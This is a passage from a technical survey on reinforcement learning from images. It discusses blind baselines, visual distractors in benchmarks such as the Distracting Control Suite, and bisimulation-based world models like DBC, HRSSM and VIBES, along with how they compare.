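A blind score applies only to the exact version of the task used to measure it. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) compares the two common versions of Hopper, one from OpenAI Gym and the other from the DeepMind Control Suite. In both, a one-legged robot simulated in MuJoCo has to hop forward. The Gym version gives a bonus for every time step on which the robot stays roughly upright, and ends the episode when it falls. In the Control Suite version, the robot has an extra joint and gets no reward while fallen, but the episode continues.

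Voelcker and colleagues trained the same algorithms on each version of Hopper, with 30 random seeds. SAC solved the Gym version but struggled with the Control Suite version. MBPO and ALM, which also learn a model of the environment, matched or beat SAC in Gym but earned no reward in the Control Suite. Early termination did not explain most of the difference, since SAC and ALM did about as well in Gym when a fall no longer ended the episode. They argue that researchers pick benchmarks by loose labels such as "legged robot" without checking what a benchmark represents, and that even the two versions of Hopper are not representative of each other.

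They did not test blind agents, but their result limits how far the 2018 finding by Zhang and colleagues extends. Zhang and colleagues used the Gym robots, where a policy earns a bonus just for delaying the robot's fall. The same policy might earn almost nothing in the Control Suite, so each version of the tasks needs its own blind baseline.

### Training blind and replaying blind

Recent experiments on physical systems show that a blind agent can fail to learn a task that does not require observations. Terpin and D'Andrea (2025), in *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery*, had agents control the spin of a cylinder in a small water channel to raise or lower its drag. They trained some agents with live measurements of the flow and others without. They also recorded the actions of the agents with measurements and replayed them as fixed sequences, without observations.

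| Change in drag | Goal: raise drag | Goal: lower drag |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and run with flow measurements | +25.5% | −32.4% |
| Same actions, replayed blind | +23.2% | −32.1% |
| Trained without flow measurements | +1.8% | −31.4% |

Blind replay worked almost as well as live control for both goals. But none of the ten agents trained without flow measurements learned to raise the drag, although they still received measurements of the drag and the motor speed. Terpin and D'Andrea link this to the fact that the agent's actions usually lower the drag at first, even when they later raise it, which steers an agent without flow measurements away from those actions. A trained blind baseline can therefore be too low, making vision look more necessary for carrying out the task than it is. Replay avoids this problem, but it needs starting conditions that hardly vary.

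Replay can also confirm that a policy uses its sensors. In *Real-time reinforcement learning for turbulent state-dependent control in a bluff-body wake* (2025), an agent moved two flaps at the back of a model vehicle in a wind tunnel and cut its drag by 3.6 per cent. Replaying the same flap movements without feedback did not reproduce the reduction. The wake behind the vehicle switches from side to side at random, so the recorded movements soon stop matching it.

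In robot manipulation, "blind" usually means without a camera, not open-loop. The blind policy in *Blind Precise Assembly* (2026) relies on the robot's joint sensors. With pegs of unfamiliar shapes, it succeeded in 36.2 per cent of episodes, compared with 3.9 per cent for a policy with a camera. *roto 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot hands without cameras, found that blind policies came close to policies with extra information at bouncing a ball, but not at harder tasks such as handling several objects at once. Joint sensors can also inflate a score that appears to measure vision. In two *ManiFeel* (2025) tasks where the camera's view is mostly blocked, "vision-only" policies did about as well as policies that received only the robot's own state.

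Large robot models can make little use of one part of a scene and depend heavily on another. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tested six models that had learned from demonstrations rather than by trial and error. One of them, π0.5, succeeded in 97 per cent of ordinary episodes and in 93 per cent of episodes where a mask hid some or all of the object it had to pick up. It still depended on its cameras, because its success rate fell to 23 per cent when it lost one of its two views. It had largely memorised where the object usually stood. When a different object stood in that place, its success rate fell to 22 per cent, which was the best result of the six models. On a real robot arm, π0.5 succeeded in all ten attempts at each of two tasks under normal conditions. After a similar swap, it succeeded once in ten attempts at one task and never at the other.

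## Distractors: variation that does not matter to the task

Benchmark designers hope to find a policy that watches a simulated robot and ignores the traffic behind it. Because the traffic also makes no difference to a policy that ignores its camera entirely, designers need an exact account of what a policy can safely ignore to distinguish the two.

### An exact definition

A distractor is variation in the observation that does not change the reward, the dynamics or the best action in each true state. Street video behind the pole-balancing task is a distractor because it changes only the image.

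Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, use a formal version of this idea, the exogenous block Markov decision process. It splits the hidden condition of the environment into a task-relevant state $s$ and a noise variable $\xi$. Together they produce the observation, but they evolve separately, and the reward depends only on $s$. In slightly simplified notation,

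$$o_t = \phi(s_t, \xi_t), \qquad r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$$

$$P(s_{t+1}, \xi_{t+1} \mid s_t, \xi_t, a_t) = T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\; P(\xi_{t+1} \mid \xi_t)$$

For a background video, $\xi$ is the number of the current frame. It goes up by 1 at every step and returns to 0 after the last frame.

The best action for an agent that knows $s$ does not depend on $\xi$, because neither the reward nor the dynamics depend on it. On the last step of an episode, an action is worth $R(s,a)$, which does not contain $\xi$. One step earlier, an action is worth the immediate reward plus the best value the agent can expect in the next state, and neither of these depends on $\xi$. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step.

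The word "block" in the name means that no two hidden states can produce the same observation. An ideal agent could therefore infer the hidden state $s$ from what it sees, whatever the background, so a distractor would not reduce its performance.

The formal version also requires that the agent's actions have no influence on $\xi$, which is stricter than the definition above. A robot's shadow moves when the robot does, but it usually has no effect on the reward. The reverse also occurs. In Reacher, a Control Suite task, a jointed arm has to touch a target that appears in a random place. The arm cannot move the target, but the target determines the reward. In *StarWM*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues therefore treat control, predictability and relevance as separate properties:

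| Content of the image | Can actions influence it? | Is it predictable? | Does it matter to the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's leg | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The robot's shadow | Yes | Yes | No |
| A target to reach | No | Yes | Yes |
| A turning fan | No | Yes | No |
| Random speckle | No | No | No |

The shadow, the fan and the speckle are distractors. Only the last column decides this, and it can change with the task.

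### Shadows and lookalikes

Suppose a shadow hides a walking robot's foot. The robot should push off if the foot is on the ground and swing the leg forward if it is in the air. The shadow meets the definition of a distractor because it doesn't change the physics, the reward or the best action in each true state. But it breaks the block condition, because two states that need different actions now look the same. If the right action earns a reward of 1, the wrong one earns 0 and the hidden foot is on the ground half the time, no policy that uses only the current image can average more than 0.5.

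Part of the lost return is therefore unavoidable, and blaming all of it on the agent overstates the agent's weakness. Such unavoidable loss can occur in existing benchmarks. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) note in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* that distractors can obscure a robot's state when the motion of the background or camera overlaps with the robot's motion.

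Memory can recover some of what a distractor hides. Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, added noise to videos of a real pendulum and trained a network to report the pendulum's angle from two successive frames. When the noise changed between frames, parts of the pendulum hidden in one frame were often visible in the other. The second frame added little information about the hidden parts when the same noise pattern covered both frames, and the network made larger errors even though it was still trained with the correct angles as labels.

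A background that looks like the agent presents a different problem. In *Principled Offline RL in the Presence of Rich Exogenous Information*, Islam, Tomar and colleagues (2022) built a dataset in which each image shows nine robots, but the recorded actions control only one. The other eight are distractors, and a learner has to work out from the data which robot is being controlled, for example by checking whose movements match the actions. If the controlled robot were in a different position each episode, even a fully trained agent would have to move before it could tell which robot it controlled.

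Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *World Models with Configurable Perception*, measured how much such lookalikes reduce success rates. They added up to eight moving objects that resembled the target to recordings of three simulated tasks, such as more T-shaped blocks in a task about pushing one. The goal, the actions and the target's path stayed the same. With eight lookalikes, existing world models kept on average 42.0 per cent of the success rate they had without any, even when trained with eight. A model that also received a written description of the task kept 83.8 per cent. The description helps because the same block can be the target under one instruction and a distractor under another.

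Relevance also depends on the setting. Islam and colleagues give the example of a robot in a busy street, which can ignore birds in the sky but not people crossing its path. Rain on a road changes both the image and the tyres' grip, so it is not purely a distractor. A video of rain behind a simulated car is purely a distractor because it does not affect the simulated physics.

### The Distracting Control Suite

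The Distracting Control Suite is the best-known benchmark built on this idea. It alters the images in its six tasks in three ways but leaves the physics unchanged. Stone and colleagues measured a blind baseline for it.

- **Background.** Real video clips from DAVIS 2017, a public collection, play around the robot. The floor is wholly or partly transparent in four of the tasks so that the video shows through.
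- **Colour.** Every object in the scene changes colour at random.
- **Camera.** The camera moves to a different angle and distance, and tilts.

Each distractor has a difficulty scale. For backgrounds it is usually the number of different clips, up to 60. For colour and camera it is a number $\beta$ from 0 to 1. The colour scale limits how far the red, green and blue values can move from the originals. The camera scale sets the largest horizontal, vertical and tilt angle and the range of distances $r$:

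$$\theta_{\max} = \frac{\pi \beta}{2}, \qquad r_0(1 - 0.5\beta) \;\le\; r \;\le\; r_0(1 + 1.5\beta)$$

where $r_0$ is the camera's original distance. The formula gives these ranges:

| $\beta$ | Largest angle | Distance as a multiple of $r_0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ("easy") | 9° | 0.95 to 1.15 |
| 0.2 ("medium") | 18° | 0.9 to 1.3 |
| 1 (maximum) | 90° | 0.5 to 2.5 |

Each of the three distractors has a static version, which changes only between episodes, and a dynamic version, which changes smoothly during an episode. The static background is a single video frame. The dynamic background is a video that plays until it reaches its first or last frame and then reverses, so there are no sudden cuts. In the dynamic version, colours and camera positions drift randomly within their limits.

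Only the backgrounds are natural signal. The colours and camera movements come from a random number generator, so a score on the full suite measures how an agent copes with a mixture of recorded and programmed variation.

Stone and colleagues trained agents on the plain tasks, then tested them with one distractor at a time. The best agents lost half their score at a colour setting of 0.6 and a camera setting of 0.2. They were far more sensitive to backgrounds. When Stone and colleagues blended background video with the original sky, scores halved before the video made up a tenth of the mixture. It made little difference whether the distractors moved.

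They then trained agents with the distractors present. This helped a great deal with backgrounds, somewhat with camera changes and hardly at all with colour. Moving the background or camera during training also helped, perhaps because each episode then showed the agent many variations instead of one.

The main benchmark combines all three distractors. The easy setting uses $\beta = 0.1$ and four videos. After 500,000 training steps, the best mean score was 836 out of 1,000 on the plain tasks and 343 in the easy dynamic setting. These results are for algorithms from 2021, and Freed and colleagues reported a mean of 701 in November 2026.

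Distractors also changed which method scored best. SAC with randomly cropped training images led on the plain tasks but fell to 270 with distractors. QT-Opt, which learns to estimate the value of each action, scored 820 on the plain tasks and 343 with distractors when it used the same cropping. The size of its drop varied widely between tasks. It kept 55 per cent of its plain score at swinging up a pole on a cart, but only 17 per cent at making a two-legged figure walk.

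### Three distractors at once

The fall to 343 was much larger than the effects of the separate distractors would suggest. Stone and colleagues compared the share of its plain score that each method kept under one distractor with the share it kept under all three. In the easy dynamic setting, a version of QT-Opt that averages its estimates over two random crops of each image (QT-Opt+DrQ) gave these results:

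| Distractor | Share of plain score kept |
|---|---|
| Camera only | 0.84 |
| Colour only | 0.93 |
| Background only | 0.83 |
| Expected for all three, if independent | 0.65 |
| **Measured for all three** | **0.33** |

If the distractors acted independently, each would remove its usual share of whatever score the others had left, and the agent would keep

$$0.84 \times 0.93 \times 0.83 \approx 0.65$$

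of its plain score. Its mean would then have fallen from 801 to about 520, but it fell to 265. The measured share was below the product in all 16 combinations of method and setting that Stone and colleagues tested, and the difference was greater when the distractors moved.

Because these figures are averages over six tasks, the averaging itself could have produced part of the effect. If the camera ruined some tasks and the background ruined others, each average would look mild while few tasks escaped damage altogether. But this could not account for a fall to 0.33. Even if the three distractors harmed entirely different tasks, their losses would add up to only

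$$0.16 + 0.07 + 0.17 = 0.40$$

and the agent would keep 0.60 of its score, provided that no distractor raised the score on any task. The distractors must therefore interact within tasks.

The scores do not show how the distractors interact. One plausible explanation is that each distractor removes a cue that helps the agent cope with the others. An agent can find a robot when only its colour or only the background is unfamiliar, but may have trouble when both are.

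A high score under each distractor alone is weak evidence of how an agent will perform where view, light and scenery all change together. The fall from 836 to 343 is also limited evidence about natural data. With moving video backgrounds alone, the two versions of QT-Opt that used random cropping kept 83 and 87 per cent of their distractor-free scores. Most of the loss appeared only when programmed colour and camera changes were added to the video.

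### Why structure over time matters

Backgrounds also differ in how they change from one frame to the next. In Li's experiments with bouncing balls and natural video, the balls were enough to defeat one of the three agents. Kim, Ha and Kim (2025), in *Self-Predictive Dynamics for Generalization of Vision-based Reinforcement Learning*, made a similar comparison between a changing pattern of coloured circles and real driving video. They also trained agents with the circles and tested them with the video. On the Walker Walk task, three of the older methods they tested scored as follows:

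| Method | Trained and tested with circles | Trained and tested with video | Trained with circles, tested with video |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | 494 | 104 | 271 |
| CURL | 917 | 812 | 408 |
| SODA | 869 | 404 | 754 |

With video instead of circles, DrQ scored nearly four fifths lower and CURL about a ninth lower. The last column helps explain why. DrQ and SODA scored higher in front of the video when they had never trained with it, so the video must have interfered with their learning more than with their ability to act. CURL scored higher when it had trained with the video.

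Circles and driving scenes differ in detail and in how much of the image they fill, as well as in motion. To isolate the effect of time, Gulati and Nemenman changed only how long a noise pattern lasts. In the version they used for the pendulum videos, the noise $\eta_t$ at each pixel follows

$$\eta_t = \alpha\, \eta_{t-1} + \sqrt{1 - \alpha^2}\;\varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh random noise. If $\alpha$ is 0, every frame has a new pattern. If $\alpha$ is 1, one pattern covers the whole recording and the next recording has a different one. The strength of the noise is the same in both cases.

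They tested two systems that use contrastive learning. Such a system is given part of a recording and learns to pick what comes next from a set of candidates. The wrong candidates normally come from other recordings. If one recording has a brick wall in the background and the others have hedges, the system can choose correctly every time by looking for bricks, without learning how the pendulum moves.

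With fresh noise in every frame, both systems represented the moving object almost as well as a network trained on the correct answers. With a fixed noise pattern, their errors grew with the strength of the noise until their performance was close to random guessing. When Gulati and Nemenman took the wrong candidates from the same recording, the pattern no longer helped to identify the right candidate, and both systems recovered. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) had already found the same contrast between fixed and changing noise, and a similar failure when the only distractor was one extra motionless dot. The two studies tested whether a simple readout could recover the position of a dot or the angle of a pendulum from what the network had learned, and neither measured returns.

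An ordinary video clip resembles the fixed pattern more than the fresh noise, because successive frames look alike and different clips do not. Smooth motion does not remove the shortcut. According to an analysis in *H-JEPA* (2026), a distractor that moves predictably, such as a clock or a fan, cannot be told apart from a still background, because the earlier frames already determine each new one. Agents can still sometimes learn despite predictable motion. In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (2021), they learned to catch falling fruit in front of bouncing circles when their visual features came from predicting the future. According to the paper, though, a smaller network might use its capacity on the circles.

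Noise that changes in every frame can be harder than video. Luo and colleagues tested seven methods on 14 Control Suite tasks and found that greyscale natural video was not much harder than a plain background for some of them, but that this kind of noise was the hardest condition. Zhang, Wu and Pineau had found the opposite order in Atari in 2018. Luo and colleagues call their result surprising and do not explain it. Their noise may have been stronger, and most of their methods do not use contrastive learning. The order of difficulty evidently depends on the learning algorithm and the details of the noise.

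### The same clips in order and shuffled

In the *StarWM* experiments of September 2026, Zhang and colleagues used the same 100 clips for the ordered and shuffled backgrounds, so only the motion differed. An ordered clip plays from its first frame, one frame per simulator step, while a shuffled clip shows a random frame at every step.

The table gives four agents' scores on Walker Walk and their averages over the six tasks. For comparison, with a plain background DreamerV3 scored 954 on Walker Walk and averaged 826.

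| Agent | Walker Walk, ordered | Walker Walk, shuffled | Six-task mean, ordered | Six-task mean, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 327 | 517 | 165 | 247 |
| R2-Dreamer | 936 | 158 | 574 | 140 |
| StarWM | 905 | 851 | 437 | 472 |
| StarWM-R | 857 | 873 | 538 | 542 |

R2-Dreamer, which learns without reconstructing images, almost matched the plain-background score on Walker Walk when the clips played in order but failed when the same frames were shuffled. Testing it only on ordinary video would have made it look highly robust. DreamerV3, which reconstructs every image, did poorly in both conditions, though better with shuffled frames.

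The comparison is flawed because agents trained for 3 million steps with ordered clips but only 1 million with shuffled ones. Shorter training may account for some of R2-Dreamer's collapse, but it cannot account for all of it, since the other three agents had the same budgets and their averages rose slightly or substantially in the shuffled condition. Each result also comes from only three training runs.

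StarWM passes only selected regions of the image to its world model, and two signals train the selection. The first favours regions that help identify the action the agent has just taken, which leads it to select the robot's body. The second, a contrastive signal, favours whatever stays consistent within an episode and differs between episodes. A distractor video played in order fits that description, unlike shuffled frames, so it can draw the selection away from regions that matter to the task.

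The effect is clearest in Reacher, because the arm's actions give no information about where the target is. StarWM scored 690 with shuffled video frames, when the motionless target was the most consistent thing in view, and 391 with ordered video, which was also consistent. StarWM-R, which also learns to select regions that help predict reward, scored 789 with the ordered video. Zhang and colleagues conclude that observations alone are not enough to determine whether something predictable but outside the model's control matters to the task. Reward provides that information, but not always enough of it. In a task where a cup must catch a ball that moves only when the cup pulls it, the reward signal raised the score from about 100 to about 300 with both shuffled and ordered video, still well below the 965 that DreamerV3 scored with a plain background.

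## Learning to ignore distractors

Many world models learn to predict mostly pixels, and the reward, which depends on the task, is a tiny part of what they predict.

### Why reconstruction favours the background

Dreamer, the best-known family of agents with such a model, compresses what it has observed into a short list of numbers, the compressed state $z_t$. From this, one network redraws the current image, another predicts the reward, and a third predicts the next compressed state after a given action. In the form that Li gives, training maximises

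$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \Big[\ln p(o_t \mid z_t) + \ln p(r_t \mid z_t) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\big)\Big]$$

The first term grows as the redrawn image gets closer to the real one, and the second grows as the reward prediction improves. The last term penalizes any mismatch between the compressed state inferred with the current image and the one predicted without it.

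A colour image of 84 by 84 pixels contains 21,168 numbers, while the reward is a single number. If the robot covers 5 per cent of the image, about 20,000 of those numbers describe the background. A plain background is easy for the model to reproduce because it is always the same. A video background changes at every step, and the model can reduce its error more by reproducing a passing bus roughly than by placing a thin pole exactly.

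Freed and colleagues identify a second cause. Dreamer's model assumes that once the compressed state is known, earlier images don't help predict the current one. The compressed state therefore has to hold everything from the past that helps reconstruct the current image, including which clip is playing and the current position in it.

*Robust Robotic Control from Pixels using Contrastive Recurrent State-Space Models* (Srivastava, Talbott and colleagues, 2021) compared variants of one agent on the Distracting Control Suite's medium setting, with moving distractors. A variant with memory and a model of the dynamics averaged 244 points, but only 147 when it also had to reconstruct the image. The full method, CoRe, used contrastive learning instead of reconstruction and averaged 480.

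### Equivalent situations

Dropping reconstruction raises the question of what the compressed state should keep. One answer comes from bisimulation, an idea from theoretical computer science. Two situations are bisimilar if they give the same rewards and lead, under every action, to bisimilar situations. Formally, a grouping of states is a bisimulation if any two states $s_i$ and $s_j$ in the same group satisfy

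$$R(s_i, a) = R(s_j, a), \qquad P(G \mid s_i, a) = P(G \mid s_j, a)$$

for every action $a$ and every group $G$, where $P(G \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the next state falls in $G$.

In a toy task, a pole is either up or down, in front of either a street or a park. The agent can hold the pole in place or flip it. It earns a reward of 1 for each step that starts with the pole up. The next background is a street or a park with equal probability, whatever the agent does.

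| Situation | Reward | Pole after "hold" | Pole after "flip" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, street | 1 | Up | Down |
| Up, park | 1 | Up | Down |
| Down, street | 0 | Down | Up |
| Down, park | 0 | Down | Up |

The first two rows give the same reward and lead to the same pole positions, so they can form one group. The same is true of the last two rows. The two groups cannot merge because their rewards differ. This reduces the four situations to two groups that do not depend on the background.

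Keeping all four situations separate also satisfies the definition, since every situation is equivalent to itself. A bisimulation is therefore not guaranteed to be compact, although it is guaranteed to keep the distinctions that matter for the task. The useful one is the coarsest, which merges as many situations as the definition allows.

Exact equality is too strict for images and continuous movement, where tiny differences in reward would keep nearly all states apart. Researchers therefore use a distance that is 0 for bisimilar states and grows as their futures diverge. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, start from this version:

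$$d(s_i, s_j) = \max_a \Big[(1-c)\,|R(s_i,a) - R(s_j,a)| + c\,W\big(P(\cdot \mid s_i,a),\, P(\cdot \mid s_j,a);\, d\big)\Big]$$

The number $c$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the future. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to reshape one set of probabilities into the other when moving probability between two states costs their distance $d$. In the toy task, let $c$ be 0.9. A pole that is up and one that is down differ in reward by 1, and after either action the two are again in opposite positions. So

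$$d = 0.1 \times 1 + 0.9\,d$$

which gives $d = 1$. Two situations that differ only in the background have the same reward and the same possible futures, so their distance is 0.

### From Deep Bisimulation for Control to HRSSM

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues used this distance in a training method called Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC). DBC trains the encoder, the network that produces the compressed state, on pairs of observations, without reconstructing the images. It adjusts the encoder so that the distance between two compressed states matches the difference in their rewards plus the discounted distance between their predicted futures. Two images of the same pose in front of different backgrounds have a target distance of 0, so training moves their compressed states closer together.

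On DeepMind Control Suite tasks with Kinetics video in the background, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC) did substantially better than the other agents tested, although a reconstruction-based agent generally did best on plain backgrounds. In a simulated highway drive with changing weather and light, DBC covered 179 metres on average before the episode ended, compared with 123 for an agent that learned directly from the pixels.

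These results did not carry over well to other videos. Srivastava and colleagues ran the published code with two training clips from DAVIS, the collection used in the Distracting Control Suite, and tested it on 30 others. DBC scored 158 on Walker Walk, compared with the 550 that the original paper reported with Kinetics driving videos. The small number of training clips cannot fully explain the low score, because CURL, a contrastive method, scored 773 under the same conditions.

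Freed and colleagues blame an approximation in DBC. Measuring how far apart two futures are requires the distance DBC is still learning, so the method uses straight-line distance instead. Luo and colleagues raise a wider doubt about this line of work. Earlier evaluations looked mainly at final returns, so it was unclear whether the learned distances were accurate and whether they caused the higher scores.

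HRSSM, introduced by Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) in *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models*, combined bisimulation with masking. They removed image reconstruction from DreamerV3 and hid random blocks of the video from the encoder, which had to produce nearly the same compressed state as it would from the full video. They argue that neither bisimulation nor masking is enough alone. Masking can hide something small but important, such as the pole in the cart task, where HRSSM came slightly behind two other methods. The bisimulation distance relies on a learned model of the dynamics, which unpredictable distractors make inaccurate.

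### The VIBES objective

VIBES, the method of Freed and colleagues, does without a learned distance. Because one image may not reveal the whole state, it looks for equivalent histories, meaning everything the agent has observed and done so far. In simplified notation, its world model maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \left[\ln p(r_t \mid z_t, a_t) + \ln \frac{p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})}{p^{*}(z_t \mid \text{full history up to } t-1)}\right]$$

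The first term is high when the compressed state and the action are enough to predict the reward. In Reacher, for example, the compressed state must include the target because the reward depends on it.

The second term compares two predictions of the next compressed state. The numerator comes from the dynamics model, which receives only the current compressed state and action. The denominator comes from another network, the adversary, which also receives all the earlier images and actions. If the encoder has discarded information that helps predict the next compressed state, the adversary can recover it from the images and predict better, which makes the term negative. With a perfect adversary, the term's average is never above 0, and it reaches 0 when the full history adds no useful information and the dynamics model is correct.

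Suppose that the compressed state records which way the pole leans but not how fast it is turning. From the lean alone, the dynamics model gives a probability of 0.5 that the pole will lean left next. The adversary can work out the speed from earlier images and gives 0.99. If the pole does lean left, the second term is

$$\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx -0.68$$

An encoder that also records the speed lets the dynamics model reach 0.99, and the term rises to 0. Leaving the background video out of the compressed state carries no penalty, because neither network then has to predict it.

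Each term makes up for a weakness in the other. An encoder that gave every history the same compressed state would get 0 on the second term, because there would be nothing to predict, but it would predict rewards badly. An encoder trained only on immediate reward could ignore the pole's speed whenever that speed doesn't affect the current reward.

Neither term penalises an encoder for also keeping the background, and Freed and colleagues say that their theorems do not imply that the encoder discards distractors. The pressure to discard them comes from a bottleneck. The compressed state is a list of 50 numbers with a fixed overall size, and the encoder adds a fixed amount of random noise to each number. This limits how much information the state can carry, so encoding traffic leaves less capacity for encoding the robot. The noise also makes a perfect score unattainable in any realistic task,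 so the proof that the best solutions are bisimulations describes an ideal that the working system can only approach.

### Scores on the Distracting Control Suite

Freed and colleagues compared VIBES with ten other methods after 500,000 steps on the suite's easy setting, where the backgrounds, colours and camera all change. The table gives scores for seven of the eleven methods. The last two columns show Reacher and the other five tasks separately.

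| Method | Mean of six tasks | Reacher | Mean of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 | 930 | 655 |
| HRSSM | 599 | 598 | 599 |
| CoRe | 586 | 340 | 635 |
| CURL | 391 | 253 | 419 |
| QT-Opt with random crops | 343 | 428 | 326 |
| DreamerV3 | 277 | 332 | 266 |
| DBC | 68 | 89 | 64 |

VIBES has a clear lead in mean score, but much of it comes from Reacher. Without that task, VIBES is only 20 points ahead of CoRe, which does not use bisimulation or reconstruct images. CoRe also did significantly better on Walker Walk, with 744 against 574. Srivastava and colleagues had already explained that CoRe has trouble with Reacher because contrastive training tends to drop anything that stays constant during an episode, as the target does. When they trained CoRe for a million steps, it reached a mean of 722, so the VIBES mean of 701 partly reflects how quickly it learns.

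DBC scored 68, below the 103 that barely beat a blind agent in the suite's medium setting, so it had probably learned almost nothing from the images. A method designed around bisimulation can evidently fail completely, and the details of training matter at least as much as the definition of bisimulation.

Freed and colleagues ran two further experiments to separate the effects of VIBES's parts. When they kept the architecture but replaced the adversarial term with image reconstruction, the mean score fell from 701 to 417. When they only removed the adversary, it fell to 606, still above every competing method. Most of the gain over reconstruction therefore came from using a small compressed state that had to predict rewards and its own future, and the adversary added the other 95 points. Reconstruction was no worse on Walker Walk, where it scored 639.

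Six of the baseline scores, including those for CoRe, CURL and QT-Opt in the table, came from older papers. Freed and colleagues state that every method was tested on held-out videos. In their appendix, they give the split for their own set-up, four clips from the training part of DAVIS and four from its validation part, but do not say which clips the older papers used. The scores for CoRe, CURL and a version of SAC with memory came from Srivastava and colleagues, who list the same numbers of training and validation clips and report validation scores, so those three comparisons are probably fair.

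The other three scores, for SAC and two versions of QT-Opt, originally come from Stone and colleagues. They say that the easy setting uses four training videos, and they mention unseen videos only in a separate experiment. Their agents may therefore have been tested on the same clips they were trained on. This would have made the test easier for them, but none scored above 343, so the uncertainty does not weaken the case for VIBES.

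### Robot arms in scanned rooms

The ranking changes in Realistic ManiSkill, a benchmark that puts a simulated robot arm in front of scans of real indoor scenes. The arm lifts a cube in one task and turns a tap handle in the other. The simulator picks one of 88 scenes at the start of each episode, and the scene stays still until the episode ends.

| Method | Learned parameters | Lift Cube | Turn Faucet |
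|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, large | 10.5 million | 607 | 851 |
| VIBES | 3.3 million | 562 | 757 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 1.4 million | 509 | 365 |
| DreamerV3, small | 0.7 million | 435 | 105 |
| HRSSM | 11.0 million | 284 | 278 |

The large DreamerV3, which reconstructs every image, had a higher average than VIBES on both tasks, but with six training runs each, neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison is also not entirely even, because DreamerV3 had 203,000 interactions with the simulator and VIBES had 100,000.

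A still background takes little information to represent. Identifying one of 88 scenes takes about 6.5 bits, and the compressed state can carry the same bits throughout the episode. The scenes were also the same in training and testing, so a large network could memorise them. In the Distracting Control Suite, the video, colours and camera all keep changing, and the test clips do not appear in training.

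DreamerV3 used some of its capacity to encode the rooms. For each of a set of frames, Freed and colleagues found the five frames from other episodes with the most similar compressed states. In Lift Cube, 41 per cent of these neighbours showed the same room for the large DreamerV3, compared with 8 per cent for VIBES. An encoder that ignored the room would score about 1 per cent. The large model apparently had enough capacity for both the room and the task, while the small one did much worse, especially with the tap. Reconstruction may therefore waste capacity without harming performance, as long as the model is large and the background is simple.

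A weak baseline can also make comparisons on this benchmark misleading. Sun and colleagues used an unofficial implementation of DreamerV3 and reported a score of 138 on Turn Faucet, about half of HRSSM's 278. Freed and colleagues got 851 with the official implementation. The extra experience may explain part of the difference, but a reader of the earlier comparison would have concluded that reconstruction fails on this task.

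### Relevance depends on the reward

The main objection to bisimulation is that it defines relevance by a single reward. Suppose only the reward in the toy task changes, so that the agent now earns 1 for flipping the pole in front of a street and for holding it in front of a park. The coarsest grouping now puts both street situations together and both park situations together, because the background determines the right action and the pole is a distractor. An encoder trained on the first reward has merged the situations that the agent must now tell apart, so no policy that relies on it can average more than half the available reward.

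An encoder can also discard information that people would not normally call a distractor. In Reacher, VIBES gave similar compressed states to scenes in which the arm and the target were rotated together about the centre. This makes sense for touching the target, because the same joint movements work in each case. But an agent that later had to point the arm towards the top of the screen would need the discarded information about direction.

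In 2020, Zhang, McAllister and colleagues proved that an ideal bisimulation encoder keeps everything that causally affects the reward, now or later, so it also works for any new reward that depends only on those things. They trained an encoder on walking, froze it, and successfully used it to train new policies for standing and running. By the same argument, they say, an encoder trained on walking would not help a robot pick up objects, because the objects had no effect on the walking reward.

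Freed and colleagues agree that information discarded for one task may be essential for another, and that the representation must be learned again when the reward changes. They argue that a small model has to accept these limits to be robust. They contrast VIBES with DreamerV4, a large world model that learns general-purpose representations from unlabelled video and needs far more data and computation. They did not test the two together because DreamerV4 addresses a different problem, learning many tasks from recorded human demonstrations.

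Other researchers have tried to define relevance without a reward. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) groups states by what the agent can control. This could serve many tasks, but it risks leaving out things the agent can't control, such as the target in Reacher.

General-purpose representations do not automatically solve the problem either. *JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts et al., 2026) studied DINO-WM, a world model that predicts the future in terms of features from DINOv2, a vision network trained on a very large image collection. Changing the background of a simple maze at test time substantially reduced DINO-WM's performance, although the maze worked exactly as before. The features described the background as well as the moving object, and the world model had learned to use both.

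Their remedy, JEPA-Bisim, leaves the vision network fixed and trains a small encoder on top of it. The encoder reduces each of 196 image patches to 32 numbers, which makes the representation up to ten times smaller than DINO-WM's. It learns, without using rewards, to place two situations close together if their predicted futures are close. A planner receives the goal only at test time. Toso and colleagues report greater robustness to changed backgrounds and moving distractors in both of their tasks, the maze and one in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block. The improvement held with three vision networks.

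Without the reward, however, the definition no longer distinguishes between situations. In the toy task, the equation for the distance between "up" and "down" becomes $d = 0.9\,d$, whose only solution is 0, and all four situations collapse into one. To prevent this, Toso and colleagues add a training term that keeps the compressed states spread out. They found that the direction of greatest variation in the feature space mostly encodes background and layout, so they apply the term mainly to directions that the background does not dominate. With no reward to specify what matters, this choice assumes that the background does not. The assumption suits a maze with a changing floor pattern, but would be wrong for a task in which the agent had to read the pattern. Because the vision network stays unchanged, a new encoder for such a task could still use the discarded information.

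## What counts as unseen variation

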